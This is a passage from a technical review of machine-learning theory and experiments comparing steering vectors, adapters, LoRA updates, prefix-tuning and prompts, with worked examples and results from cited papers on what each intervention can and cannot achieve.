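A vector added to the MLP's output can equal (ΔW_d)m. If the vector is a linear function of that output, adding it is exactly equivalent to changing the weights, on every input and for changes of any size. Replacing y = W_d m with y + Ay gives (W_d + AW_d)m, which is the output of the original MLP with W_d changed by ΔW_d = AW_d. Adila and Cooper work this out for ReFT, whose edits amount to a low-rank change of W_d plus a constant.

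A block's output is the MLP's output plus the skip path, h + Attn(h), which bypasses the MLP. Adila and colleagues recommend steering this sum. In a Llama model, they found that the MLP's output was 40 to 70% of the size of the block's output, depending on the layer, and they argue that steering the MLP's output alone misses the rest. This measurement supports their argument less than it seems to, because it gives the size of the MLP's output rather than the size of the change that fine-tuning made to it. They also acknowledge in their appendix that a given vector has the same effect on the sum whether one adds it just before or just after the skip path joins.

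Where the vector is added matters only when the vector depends on the activations. An *adapter*, in their terms, is a small trained function that computes the vector from the activation at its position. An adapter after the MLP receives only the MLP's output, but one after the block receives the sum, which includes attention's contribution. If W_d were zero, an adapter after the MLP would always receive zero and could only add a constant, while an adapter after the block could still respond to the input.

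Theorem 3.1 of Adila and colleagues asks what the move to the end of the block might lose. Collect the MLP outputs for a set of tokens as the columns of a matrix X, and the skip-path values as the columns of Y. A linear adapter after the MLP adds A_p X, and one after the block adds A(X + Y). The best choice of A leaves a relative squared error of

Σ_i (σ_i² / Σ_j σ_j²) sin² θ_i.

Here the σ_i are the singular values of A_p X, which measure how strongly A_p X varies along each of several patterns across the tokens. θ_i is the angle between the i-th pattern and the nearest one that X + Y can produce. The proof uses ordinary least squares. A matrix multiplied by X + Y can only combine the rows of X + Y, so the product cannot reproduce any part of A_p X that lies outside their span.

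As a small example, suppose the MLP computes ReLU(x), which is x for positive x and zero otherwise, and the inputs are Y = (−1, 1). The MLP's outputs are then X = (0, 1), and X + Y = (−1, 2). An adapter after the MLP that doubles its output adds (0, 1). An adapter after the block can add only multiples of (−1, 2), and the multiple closest to (0, 1) is (−0.4, 0.8). The squared error is 0.2, or 20% of the squared size of the target.

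The error is zero if the MLP outputs and the skip-path values occupy separate subspaces, because the adapter can then isolate the MLP's part of the sum. Adila and colleagues also expect the error to be small when the skip path contributes little, but that fits poorly with their reason for steering after the block, which is that the skip path contributes a lot. The theorem compares two kinds of steering, so it does not bound the distance between steering and fine-tuning.

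### What each can do that the other cannot

The same ReLU block separates steering from fine-tuning. Without any intervention it computes x + ReLU(x), placed in the first coordinate of a two-dimensional stream whose second coordinate is zero. Adila and colleagues allow fine-tuning to change only the output weights of the MLP, and steering to apply a linear map to the block's output. The possible results are then

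- fine-tuning: (x + α₁ ReLU(x), α₂ ReLU(x))
- steering: (β₁(x + ReLU(x)), β₂(x + ReLU(x)))

Fine-tuning cannot reweight the skip path, so x always has coefficient 1 in the first coordinate and 0 in the second. Steering can rescale x, but only together with ReLU(x). Combining fine-tuning and steering can make the first coordinate almost any combination γ₁x + γ₂ReLU(x).

Suppose the target is the absolute value |x|, which equals −x + 2ReLU(x) and is 1 at both x = −1 and x = 1. The fine-tuned block outputs −1 at x = −1 for any α₁, because ReLU(−1) is zero. The steered block outputs −β₁ at x = −1 and 2β₁ at x = 1, and no β₁ makes both equal to 1. Using both interventions, changing the MLP's output weight from 1 to −2 and multiplying the block's output by −1 gives −(x − 2ReLU(x)), which is |x|.

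Their Proposition 4.1 extends this to any dimension. Let F(x) be the inner activations of the MLP, and let the desired output be Ax + BF(x). Multiplying the block's output by A turns the skip term x into Ax, and setting the MLP's output matrix to A⁻¹B then makes the MLP term BF(x). This works whenever A has an inverse, which is why the proposition covers "almost any" combination. The printed proof mistakenly inverts A − I instead of A, but the result still holds.

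The separation depends on the restrictions placed on each method. The set-up fixes F, but full fine-tuning can change it. With a second ReLU unit, the MLP could compute x as ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) and cancel the skip path by itself. A non-linear adapter could also produce |x| from the block's output, by mapping −1 to 1 and 2 to 1. The proposition therefore concerns linear adapters and output-matrix updates within one block, and the separation may not hold in a network of many blocks.

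### Adapters tested against full fine-tuning

Adila and colleagues trained adapters of the form h + W₂φ(W₁h) at the end of every block, with W₁ of size r × d and W₂ of size d × r. In most experiments φ was the identity, so the adapter added W₂W₁h. The added term depends on h, as in a LoRA update, so these adapters are not steering vectors in the usual sense. At rank 8, each adapter also has 16d trained parameters, compared with d for a steering vector.

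They trained on six tasks, including BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), Winogrande, GSM8K (school mathematics) and ListOps (arithmetic on nested lists). With rank 8, the adapters trained about 0.04% of the parameters and LoRA about 0.45%. The table gives the average difference from full fine-tuning in percentage points. The last column is for a variant that instead uses one fixed vector per layer.

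| Model | LoRA, rank 8 | ReFT | Adapter, rank 8 | Adapter, rank 1 | Fixed vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −2.2 | −6.5 | −0.2 | −2.8 | −2.6 |
| Gemma-3-1B | −1.7 | −10.9 | −0.7 | −1.5 | −4.7 |
| Qwen 3 4B | +0.8 | −4.7 | −0.9 | −2.4 | −3.4 |

This is the basis for the claim that steering comes within 0.2 to 0.9% of full fine-tuning. Adila and colleagues' ICML abstract gives 0.4 to 1.5% instead. Both ranges are for the adapters. Fixed vectors did clearly worse on all three models, and the difference was largest on some of the harder tasks. On ListOps, Qwen scored 77.1% after full fine-tuning, 74.0% with the rank-8 adapters and 65.3% with fixed vectors. A larger model, Llama-3.1-8B, lost only 1.7 points on average with fixed vectors.

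Some differences between tasks also cancel out in the averages. On Llama-3.2-1B, the adapter was 2.0 points worse than full fine-tuning on BoolQ and 1.9 points better on Winogrande. The fully fine-tuned Gemma model scored 51.4% on Winogrande, where guessing gives about 50%, so matching that score is weak evidence that the adapter works as well as full fine-tuning.

The results held in two other kinds of training. Adila and colleagues tuned Llama-3.1-8B on about 52,000 instructions and compared its answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, correcting for length. The fully fine-tuned model won 11.5% of comparisons, the adapters 11.0 to 11.3% and LoRA at most 10.5%, with standard errors of about half a point. Under reinforcement learning on GSM8K, the adapters raised the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model from 10.2% to about 84.5%, and LoRA raised it to 81.5%.

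A trained linear adapter can reach a fine-tuned model's accuracy without matching its output probabilities or reproducing what fine-tuning did to the activations. The oracle matches the fine-tuned model's next-token probabilities exactly, but when Adila and Cooper replaced it with its best linear approximation, the match became about as poor as ReFT's, or slightly worse. The oracle vectors lay close to a low-dimensional subspace, but the function from activations to vectors was too far from linear for the approximation to work well.

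On Qwen models with 1.7 billion parameters or more, adapters with a non-linear φ did no better than linear ones. Adila and colleagues interpret this as support for the first-order analysis. But the result concerns how the added vector depends on h, whereas the first-order analysis requires that vector to be small, and a linear adapter can add a very large one.

Adila and colleagues also tested the separation result by training LoRA and adapters together. Without any constraint, this helped little. Early in training, the same remaining errors drive both updates, and on Winogrande the two wrote to nearly the same directions. They therefore restricted the adapter to directions that the LoRA update did not use. This constraint is in some tension with the theory, because in the |x| example both changes have to act on the same coordinate.

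Joint training scored up to 3.8 points higher than either method alone. That figure appears to come from BoolQ on Llama-3.2-1B, where joint training scored 88.5% and rank-8 LoRA scored 84.7%. Rank-16 LoRA, which has slightly more parameters than the joint method, scored 88.4%. Across three models and three tasks, joint training beat rank-16 LoRA five times, tied once and lost three times. The gains are small enough that extra parameters could explain much of them, so they are weak evidence that the separation matters in practice.

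### Turning LoRA updates into fixed vectors

Kunda and colleagues start from LoRA updates that already work and ask which fixed vectors come closest to them. Suppose there are n updates, each trained for one behaviour, and give each a strength s_k:

W(s) = W + s₁ΔW₁ + … + s_nΔW_n.

At s = 0 this is the base model, and s_k = 1 switches the k-th behaviour fully on. The activation at a chosen layer is then a function h(x, s) of the input and the strengths, and near s = 0 it is

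h(x, s) = h(x, 0) + J(x)s + r(s).

The k-th column of the matrix J(x), called the Jacobian, is the rate at which the activation changes as s_k rises from zero. It is a steering vector for behaviour k, and one can combine behaviours by adding their columns. Taylor's theorem bounds the remainder:

|r(s)| ≤ ½ |s|² Σ_i max |H_i|,

where H_i holds the second derivatives of the i-th coordinate of the activation with respect to the strengths, and the maximum runs over all strengths between 0 and s.

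J(x) still depends on the input. To get fixed vectors, Kunda and colleagues average it over M sample activations, which gives the matrix J̄ with the smallest mean squared error. Their bound on that error is

(1/M) Σ_m |J(x_m) − J̄|² ≤ L²Q²/2.

L is the largest distance between two samples, and Q is the fastest rate at which J(x) changes with x. The proof is that the left-hand side equals half the average squared difference in J(x) between pairs of samples, and no pair can differ by more than QL.

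The earlier rank-one update, with u = (1, 0) and a = (0.5, 0), shows that the two errors are independent. The Taylor remainder is zero because the output of a single linear map is exactly proportional to the strength. The averaging error is nonzero because the averaged vector is off by 0.5 on each of the two inputs, which gives a mean squared error of 0.25. With L = 2 and Q = 0.5, the bound is 0.5.

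Kunda and colleagues also developed HeRD-Merging, which combines LoRA updates in a way that makes them easier to translate. It adds a small correction matrix for each combination of behaviours and scales the corrections to reduce both the curvature and the variation of J(x) across prompts. Each correction is weighted by the product of the strengths of the behaviours in its combination, so it disappears when only one behaviour is on.

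They tested three behaviours: explaining everything by an elaborate analogy, answering in bullet points, and writing in archaic, overblown language. For each behaviour, they trained rank-8 LoRA updates on three models. They generated 100 answers for each of the eight on-off combinations and used trained classifiers to detect each behaviour. Each behaviour's score is an average over every combination that includes it, and they report no separate figure for a behaviour used alone.

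When applied at one layer, the vectors produced the requested behaviour 46.4% of the time with HeRD-Merging and 42.6% with plain addition of the updates, compared with 30.3% for the best of five other steering methods. Most of this lead came from one model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, on which they scored 64.7% and the best alternative scored 25.4%. On Gemma-4-E2B, the lead was 0.7 percentage points.

A comparison with the LoRA weights themselves is more relevant to equivalence. All figures in the table use HeRD-Merging.

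| Model | Merged weights | Fixed vectors at all layers | Fixed vectors at one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 92.4% | 81.2% | 64.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 78.9% | 35.4% | 42.5% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 68.5% | 34.3% | 32.0% |

On Qwen the vectors kept most of the effect. On the other two models they lost half or more, and the loss depended heavily on the behaviour. Mistral used analogies in 76.0% of answers with the merged weights and in 0.3% with vectors at all layers, while its use of bullet points fell from 93.8% to 64.7%. A steering method that hardly produced the other two behaviours still scored about 33% on bullet points, presumably because the models often use them anyway, so the 64.7% may overstate the vectors' effect.

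### Where the approximation fails

All these tests used full strength, s_k = 1, but the derivative describes the effect near s = 0. With three behaviours on, |s|² is 3, so if the curvature is the same, the bound on the remainder is three times as large as with one.

A gated MLP is strongly curved in its weights because it multiplies its weight matrices together. In the one-dimensional example, raising all three weights from 1 to 1 + s multiplies the output by (1 + s)³. At s = 0.1 the output grows by 33.1%, against a first-order estimate of 30%. At s = 1 it grows by 700%, against an estimate of 300%. A LoRA update rarely doubles a model's weights, but its effects also pass through many layers. Steering at all layers adds another problem, because Kunda and colleagues compute each derivative at the base model's activations, and steering the earlier layers changes the activations that the later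 layers receive.

Xu and colleagues varied the strength of steering vectors, LoRA updates and changes to a single weight matrix in Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and measured the log-odds of an answer that shows a target trait against a matching answer that does not. For all three, the log-odds rose linearly at low strength, then levelled off. The probability of giving either answer, which they use as a measure of coherence, was highest near zero strength and fell as the strength grew in either direction. Extrapolating from the slope at zero would therefore overstate the effect of a strong intervention and miss the loss of coherence.

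Xu and colleagues explain this by supposing that strong interventions push activations out of the region that the later layers learned to handle. Normalisation probably contributes to the levelling off, because the normalised activation approaches the direction of the vector alone as the vector's strength grows, so further increases change little.

In the experiments of Adila and colleagues, fixed vectors probably did worse than adapters because the adapters' effect depends on the input. Size and curvature don't explain the gap, since training could choose the best vector directly. Input dependence may also explain why the vectors failed on Gemma in the tests by Kunda and colleagues. The sample outputs from that model are ordinary answers with no sign of the requested behaviour, whereas several other methods produced repeated words or symbols. The vectors therefore seem to have been too weak,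 which is what averaging would cause if the LoRA update pushed in different directions on different prompts. For example, if a rank-one update adds u on half the prompts and −u on the other half, the average vector is zero, so increasing its strength has no effect.

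## Theorems on what prompts, prefixes and low-rank updates can reach

The token-patch theorem expresses the effect of any prompt on a single token as a change of weights. The reverse is often impossible, because some weight changes have effects that no prompt can produce. Several theorems make this limit precise, while others show that the right prompt can make a transformer compute almost anything. These results are compatible because most of the limits apply to a model whose weights are already fixed, whereas most proofs of universal reach concern a model whose weights were chosen so that prompting would work.

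### What a prefix does to an attention head

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, examine a single attention head, one of several copies of attention that run side by side in a layer. For a given query q, let e_j = exp(q · k_j / √d_k) be the weight of token j before normalisation. Without a prefix, token j gets the share A_j = e_j / Σ_r e_r of the head's attention. A prefix of one trained vector adds a term e_s to the denominator and changes nothing else, so token j now gets

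e_j / (e_s + Σ_r e_r) = (1 − α) A_j, where α = e_s / (e_s + Σ_r e_r).

Here α is the share of attention that goes to the prefix, and the weight on every input token shrinks by the same fraction. If a head gives two tokens weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and the prefix takes half the attention, the weights become 0.3 and 0.2. The ratio stays 3 to 2 whatever the prefix, so no prefix can make this head attend more to the second token than to the first. Fine-tuning can, because it can change the query and key matrices and therefore e_j.

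The head's output without the prefix is t = Σ_j A_j v_j, where v_j is the value of token j. With the prefix it is

t′ = (1 − α) t + α v_s,

where v_s is the value of the prefix vector. If the two tokens have values (1, 0) and (0, 1), then t = (0.6, 0.4), and a prefix with value (2, 2) that takes half the attention changes this to (1.3, 1.2).

The added term, which Petrov and colleagues call a bias, is closer to a rank-one update, since its direction v_s is fixed and its amount α depends on the query. Unlike a rank-one update, a prefix cannot reverse that direction for some inputs, because α is always between 0 and 1. It also cannot add v_s without shrinking t. A longer prefix adds a weighted average of several values, which makes more directions available. In the prefixes they examined, however, the split of attention among the prefix vectors barely changed between inputs. They suggest that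 it is difficult for one vector to both attract attention and set the direction of the bias.

He et al. had earlier published a similar analysis, and *Probing via Prompting* credits them with the idea of viewing prefixes as adapters. With a prefix of p vectors, attention compares the query with p trained keys, passes the scores through a softmax and uses the results to combine p trained values. An adapter of the form h + W₂φ(W₁h) follows the same steps, with W₁ in place of the keys, φ in place of the softmax and W₂ in place of the values. The main difference is that the prefix shares its softmax with the input.

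### Learning a new task and eliciting an old one

To test whether the limit matters, Petrov and colleagues trained a transformer with one layer and one head to sort ten digits into ascending order, which it did with 91% accuracy. Full fine-tuning on descending order gave 85% accuracy on that task, while tuning a one-vector prefix instead gave 0%. The head had learned to attend to the smallest digits first, and a prefix cannot reverse that order.

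Prefixes did much better when the model already had the skill. A one-layer model with four heads learned four tasks together: sorting in ascending order, sorting in descending order, adding 1 to every digit, and adding 2 to every digit. Nothing in the input indicated which task to do, so the model got each one right about a quarter of the time. A prefix trained for one task raised accuracy on that task to between 90% and 98%.

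Prefixes could also combine skills. In a deeper model trained on the same four tasks, a prefix of ten vectors reached 93% on sorting the digits and then adding 1, which the model had never seen. It reached only 1% on replacing each digit with the number of times it occurs in the sequence. A rank-one LoRA update to the MLPs learned this counting task with 92% accuracy, while a prefix with exactly as many trained parameters scored 0%. (The paper describes the model as having 40 layers in the prefix experiment and 4 in the LoRA comparison, though it also describes the pre-training as identical.)

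The number of parameters therefore doesn't explain why the prefix failed to learn to count. The attention formula doesn't fully explain it either, because it gives a strict limit only for the first layer. A prefix that solves the task may exist even though training didn't find it.

### Deeper layers

The formula assumes that the prefix leaves the head's other inputs unchanged. This is true in the first layer, but every later layer receives vectors that the prefix has already altered. Petrov and colleagues work out the effect for two attention layers with nothing in between. Let H be the matrix that combines the second layer's query and key matrices, so that the score between positions i and j is t_iᵀH t_j, up to a constant factor. With the prefix in the first layer, this becomes

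(1 − α_i)(1 − α_j) t_iᵀH t_j + α_i(1 − α_j) v_sᵀH t_j + α_j(1 − α_i) t_iᵀH v_s + α_iα_j v_sᵀH v_s.

The term with v_sᵀH t_j can favour some tokens over others. Suppose it raises the score of the second token in the earlier example by 1.1 and nothing else changes. The exponential then triples that token's weight relative to the first, so 0.6 and 0.4 become 1/3 and 2/3. The prefix has now reversed their order, which it could not do in its own layer. Unlike fine-tuning, it still cannot change H, which determines how the match between two particular tokens affects attention.

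Petrov and colleagues leave open how far their limits apply to large models. They first wrote that prompts and prefixes "cannot learn novel tasks that require new attention patterns", and later softened this to "may not be able to". They also conclude that a prompt cannot create bad behaviour, so when an adversarial prompt makes an aligned model misbehave, alignment training must have masked the behaviour rather than removed it. This conclusion depends on the limit holding in deep models, which the theorem does not establish.

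*PrefixMemory-Tuning* (Wang, Chen et al., 2025) measured attention in large language models and found that prefixes changed it considerably but performed worse than LoRA updates with a similar number of parameters. The changes in attention are consistent with the formula, which allows them after the first layer, but they make fixed attention patterns a poor explanation for why prefixes perform worse in large models.

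Wang, Chen and colleagues blame the competition for attention between prefix and input. If all scores are equal, a prefix of 20 vectors takes half the attention from an input of 20 tokens but only 1% from an input of 1,980. A long prefix can therefore take most of the attention from the input, while a short one hardly affects a long text. In Li and Liang's original experiments, performance rose with prefix length up to 200 vectors for summarisation and 10 for describing tables, then fell slightly. That fits this explanation, although overfitting could cause the same pattern.

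Their alternative takes the trained part out of the softmax. It leaves t unchanged and adds φ(q)ᵀM, where M is a trained matrix and φ is a fixed non-linear function. Over six tests with few training examples, it averaged 8.1 percentage points higher than LoRA and 29.4 points higher than prefix-tuning. This is only indirect evidence for their diagnosis, because the method also replaces the prefix's keys and values with an unrestricted matrix, and either change could explain the gain.

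### Two examples that no prompt can memorise

Geometrically, the formula t′ = (1 − α)t + αv_s means that a prefix moves the head's output part of the way towards a point, v_s. With several prefix vectors, the point is a weighted average of their values and depends only on the query, not on the rest of the input. Suppose that two inputs end in the same token, so that the query is the same, and that the head's output there is 0 for one input and 1 for the other. No prefix can swap these outputs, because the point is the same for both inputs, and it would have to be above 1 to raise 0 to 1 and below 0 to lower 1 to 0. A weight change can swap them by reversing the sign of the value matrix and adding a bias of 1.

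Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023) turn this idea into a theorem in *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning*. For any one-layer transformer that meets certain conditions, which they argue are mild, they construct a data set of two examples that no soft prompt of any length can fit exactly. They confirmed this in an experiment with ten-dimensional vectors. Lengthening the prompt beyond a certain point stopped reducing the error, whereas a rank-two LoRA update to the MLP brought it below 10⁻¹⁰.

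The same geometry shows that a prefix, unlike a steering vector, shrinks the distance between outputs. Steering by 5 moves the outputs 0 and 1 to 5 and 6. A prefix that takes half the attention for both inputs and pulls towards 10 moves them to 5 and 5.5. If it instead takes 1% of the attention and pulls towards 500, it moves them to 5 and 5.99. A prefix can thus approximate steering by taking little attention and having a very large value.

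Wang, Chauhan and colleagues also prove that a prompt may need at least n vectors of d numbers each to memorise n examples, while a LoRA update with on the order of nd numbers is enough. The two amounts are of the same order, so the comparison does not prove that LoRA needs fewer parameters.

They also extend the analysis to many layers. If no attention block or MLP magnifies differences between its inputs, the transformer is invertible, so two different inputs can never produce exactly the same output vectors. Limiting the size of the prompt helps guarantee this condition, and they found that soft prompts for LLaMA-7B grew steadily during training. Most tasks, however, only require two inputs to lead to the same next token, which different output vectors can still do.

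### Prompting as evidence about the task

*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) derives limits on prompting from how a model was trained instead of from its architecture. Suppose pre-training repeatedly picks a task at random and trains the model to predict sequences from it. A model that learns this perfectly is a Bayesian predictor. It starts with the probability each task had in pre-training, updates these probabilities as it reads, and averages the tasks' predictions, weighted by the updated probabilities.

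A prompt gives such a model more evidence about the task. The right prompt can raise the probability of one task almost to 1, provided that the task had some probability in pre-training. But evidence usually narrows the possibilities, so in general no prompt can make the model's predictions match a chosen mixture of tasks. A prompt also cannot produce behaviour unlike that of any task in pre-training.

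Their example is a coin whose chance of heads is unknown, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. After k heads in n flips, the best estimate of the chance of heads on the next flip is (k + 1)/(n + 2). Prompting this predictor with 20 heads and 80 tails adapts it to a coin that lands heads 20% of the time, bringing its estimate to 20.6%.

No prompt made of coin flips can adapt the predictor to an equal mixture of a 20% coin and an 80% coin. The correct predictor for this mixture starts with a 50% probability of heads, climbs quickly if the flips come up heads, and never goes above 80%. The unprompted predictor also starts at 50% but reaches 92% after ten heads in a row. A prompt of 50 heads and 50 tails concentrates its estimate of the coin's bias so tightly around 50% that ten more heads raise its prediction to only 54%.

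The proof is that the model's distribution over coins starts flat and has at most one peak after any sequence of flips, whereas the mixture needs two. The limit therefore depends on the pre-training distribution. If pre-training had used only two coins, with 1/3 and 2/3 chances of heads, a prompt with equal numbers of heads and tails would leave both coins equally likely. Genewein and colleagues also show that an idealised predictor covering every computable hypothesis can be prompted to approximate any computable distribution, although the prompt may have to be very long.

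They tested the theory on a transformer with one attention layer and on an LSTM, a kind of recurrent network, both of width 128. Each network first learned to predict sequences of 100 flips from random coins. They then tuned prompts or weights on sequences of 50 flips from the target and tested the result on 2,048 sequences of 200 flips.

| Network and target | Hard prompt, best of all 64 six-flip sequences | Soft prompt, six vectors | LoRA, rank 4 (transformer only) |
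|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, 20% coin | falls short | optimal | performs very well |
| Pretrained, two-coin mixture | falls short | improves, but falls short | optimal |
| Untrained transformer, two-coin mixture | ineffective | close to optimal | very effective |
| Untrained transformer, random coins | ineffective | close to optimal | very effective |

A hard prompt of six flips cannot match even the 20% coin, because the closest first estimates it can produce are 12.5% and 25%. Lengthening the soft prompt to 25 vectors did not eliminate the gap on the mixture.

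Most surprisingly, six trained vectors made a transformer with random weights predict coin flips almost optimally. This network had no pre-training tasks to select from, so a soft prompt can do more than select a task. Genewein and colleagues note that their theory does not cover soft prompts, since no sequence of flips corresponds to them. But predictions deteriorated quickly beyond the 50 flips used for tuning, and the untrained LSTM hardly responded to soft prompts. On language tasks, *Probing via Prompting* found that prefixes for a randomly initialised GPT-2 did barely better than always choosing the most common label.

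Nobody knows the distribution of a large language model's pre-training tasks, so it is hard to say in advance which tasks count as new. The theory explains why some prompts fail but cannot yet predict which ones will fail in such a model.

### Limits on hard prompts

Hard prompts are further limited by the vocabulary. If a model always picks the most likely next token, a one-token prompt from a vocabulary of V tokens can produce at most V different completions. Petrov and colleagues got 24,426 different completions from LLaMA-7B by trying each of its 32,000 tokens as the prompt. They found 46,812 different ten-token completions when they instead varied a single soft-prompt vector, without searching exhaustively.

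Good hard prompts can also be difficult to find. In *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove that deciding whether a prompt of limited length achieves a given loss on a task is NP-complete, even if the task has only one question and answer. No known algorithm solves every instance of an NP-complete problem efficiently. Their proof translates 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem about satisfying logical conditions, into a search for a prompt. This is a worst-case result about transformers built to encode 3-SAT, so the search may be much easier for ordinary models.

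Their other theorems concern which answers prompts can produce. Even if the prompt's length can grow as any fixed power of the answer's length, there are sets of questions for which no transformer can be prompted to give every possible set of answers to within a given loss. The proof uses two questions whose outputs become more alike as the prompt gets longer.

The length of the prompt matters in both directions:

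- If the prompt grows more slowly than the answer, its effect on the average loss per token shrinks towards zero.
- If the prompt grows much faster than the answer, the model becomes about equally likely to give that answer to any two questions that have the same length and the same last token.

In some transformers, prompts avoid both problems if their length stays proportional to the answer's. The cause is the competition for attention that Wang, Chen and colleagues describe, in the limit of very long texts.

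These theorems imply little about prompts of ordinary length. Attention scores in a fixed transformer are bounded, so any one token's share of attention must eventually shrink as the text grows. But a token that scores 10 points above the others gets about 22,000 times as much attention as each of them, so this shrinkage may appear only in extremely long texts.

The result on short prompts also measures the loss on each token given the earlier part of the answer. Once an answer has begun in French, a model will tend to continue in French even without an instruction to do so. The instruction can therefore determine the language of the whole answer while having little effect on the average loss. Yu and colleagues recommend keeping prompt length in proportion to answer length, which goes further than their theorems justify.

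### Models built to be prompted

Other theorems show that prompts can reach almost any function if we can choose the model. For any desired accuracy, Wang, Chauhan and colleagues construct a single transformer that, given the right soft prompt, can approximate any sequence-to-sequence function whose output changes at no more than a fixed rate as the input changes.

The proof rounds inputs and outputs to a grid, lists every function on the grid, and assigns each one a prompt. Suppose the grid has steps of 0.1, and inputs and outputs consist of two tokens with two coordinates each. There are then 10,000 possible inputs and 10^40,000 functions. A prompt vector on the same grid has only 100 possible values, so the prompt needs 20,000 vectors to distinguish all the functions, or two for every possible input, and is in effect a table in which the transformer looks up the function's outputs.

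Petrov and colleagues gave a smaller construction of this kind. A single prompt vector with V coordinates can specify any mapping from V tokens to V tokens by storing one answer in each coordinate. This is compatible with their limit because the attention pattern can stay the same for every mapping. They doubt that ordinary pretrained models work this way.

Petrov, Torr and Bibi later proved in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (2024) that prefix-tuning a single attention head is enough to approximate any continuous function. They also bound the prefix length needed for a given precision. *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025) reports that, for functions on whole sequences, the required depth grows in proportion to sequence length. *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025) reaches a similar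 result with eight layers and a special activation function.

*Ask, and it shall be given* proves that one finite transformer can compute any computable function when given the right hard prompt. Yu and colleagues reconcile this with their own incompleteness theorem by noting that the transformer is specially constructed. That cannot be the whole explanation, because their theorem covers every transformer of the type they define, including specially constructed ones. They also mention that the construction resembles an earlier one by Pérez and colleagues, which used hard attention. Hard attention is probably the more important difference, because it gives all its weight to the highest-scoring token, so longer texts do not dilute it.

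Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, point out that nothing guarantees that training will find the weights these proofs require. They instead prove a universality result for random weights. Their model has one softmax attention layer and takes a single token x as input. To approximate a function f, they take n points x_i with known values y_i = f(x_i), and estimate f(x) as the average of the y_i, each weighted by exp(−|x − x_i|²/2h²). Points near x count most, and h sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.

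Softmax attention also computes a weighted average with exponential weights. For each known point, Hsu and Lai therefore solve linear equations to find a prompt vector with the right attention score and the value y_i. They add a constant to all the prompt's scores so that the attention weight of x on itself is almost zero. The equations have a solution for almost every random choice of model weights.

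This complicates the distinction between fixed and constructed models, since nobody designed these weights to be prompted. It is still consistent with the limit on attention ratios, because the input is a single token and there are no ratios between input tokens to preserve. The prompt also takes nearly all the attention, so it replaces the head's own output instead of adding to it.

As in the other constructions, the prompt has to describe the function point by point. For functions that change at a limited rate, halving the error requires about 3 times as many prompt vectors if the inputs lie on a line, but about 64 times as many if they fill a ten-dimensional space.

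### How much rank LoRA needs

The main theorems on LoRA ask what rank it takes to turn one network into another. Zeng and Lee (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation*, begin with a frozen network of L linear layers, each of which multiplies its input by a D × D matrix. Let E be the difference between a target matrix and the product of the frozen ones. If every layer gets an update of rank R, the product changes by a matrix of rank at most RL. Zeng and Lee prove that, under mild conditions, the smallest possible error is

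σ_{RL+1}(E),

the largest singular value of E that remains after removing the first RL. The error is zero once RL reaches the rank of E. With D = 1,000 and ten layers, for example, rank 100 is enough for any target matrix.

For networks with ReLU units, they add large biases to the intermediate layers, so that every unit receives a positive input and acts as a linear map. A group of frozen layers can then imitate one layer of the target. The rank that suffices is

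R ≥ D × (depth of the target) / (depth of the frozen network).

Updates to a transformer's attention matrices are enough to reach a target model of the same size if their rank is half the embedding size. In GPT-3 that rank would be 6,144, far above the range usually used in low-rank fine-tuning.

At these ranks, LoRA saves no parameters. An update of rank D/2 to a D × D matrix has D² parameters, as many as the matrix itself. In the ReLU case, the updates together have twice as many parameters as the target has weights. The theorems show that a large enough update can overwrite one network with another, which is different from adapting a model with a small update.

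A lower rank is enough if the target is already close to the frozen network, because E then has few large singular values. Practical uses of LoRA depend on this, but the theorems do not establish how often it holds for language models. Zeng and Lee also prove only that suitable updates exist, not that training would find them.

### Which separations depend on the model

The results differ in how much they assume about the model.

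| Result | Models it covers |
|---|---|
| A prefix leaves the ratios of attention in the first layer unchanged | every transformer with softmax attention |
| Some pairs of examples defeat soft prompts of every length | every one-layer transformer that meets certain conditions |
| No hard prompt produces the two-coin mixture | ideal predictors pretrained on uniformly random coins |
| Hard prompts of polynomial length cannot produce every set of answers | every transformer of a standard type |
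| A soft prompt can approximate any function in a broad class | transformers built for the purpose |
| A soft prompt can approximate a broad class of functions of one token | almost every random attention layer of a certain form |
| LoRA of high enough rank can produce any target network | almost every frozen network at least as deep as the target |

The strongest theoretical case for separating soft prompts from LoRA concerns fixed one-layer models, where even an arbitrarily long prompt may fail to fit two particular examples that a small update to the MLP can fit. The separation disappears if one can choose a deep enough model in advance, because that model can be built to compute whatever function the prompt encodes. The gap between hard and soft prompts depends less on the model, since there are only finitely many hard prompts of a given length.

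A pretrained language model lies between these cases. Its weights are fixed, but it has many layers and has learned many general procedures for using its input, so neither the one-layer limits nor the constructions determine what these interventions can make it do. The counting task is evidence that a gap between prefixes and LoRA can persist in a model with several layers, but that model was tiny and had learned only four tasks. For large models, most of the evidence comes from experiments that try to substitute one intervention for another.

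## Experiments that replace a prompt with steering or with training

Researchers can also test directly whether steering or training can replace a prompt. They record how a model behaves with the prompt, remove the prompt, and try to restore the behaviour by adding vectors to the activations or by training the weights. For simple tasks and personality traits, vectors can work about as well as the prompt. Complex instructions are harder to replace, and a model with a document encoded in its weights still answers questions about it less accurately than a model with the document in its prompt.

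### One vector in place of several examples

Two groups found that a single vector can carry much of what a model learns from examples in its prompt. In *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) took the activation at the last arrow of a prompt such as "hot → cold, up → down, dark →" and inserted this "task vector" at the same position in a prompt without examples, such as "big →". The model then tended to carry out the original task, here giving the opposite of "big". In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) traced the information to a small number of attention heads and added up their outputs to get a "function vector". This vector triggered the task even in ordinary prose unlike the original prompts. To some extent, function vectors could also be added together to trigger more complex tasks.

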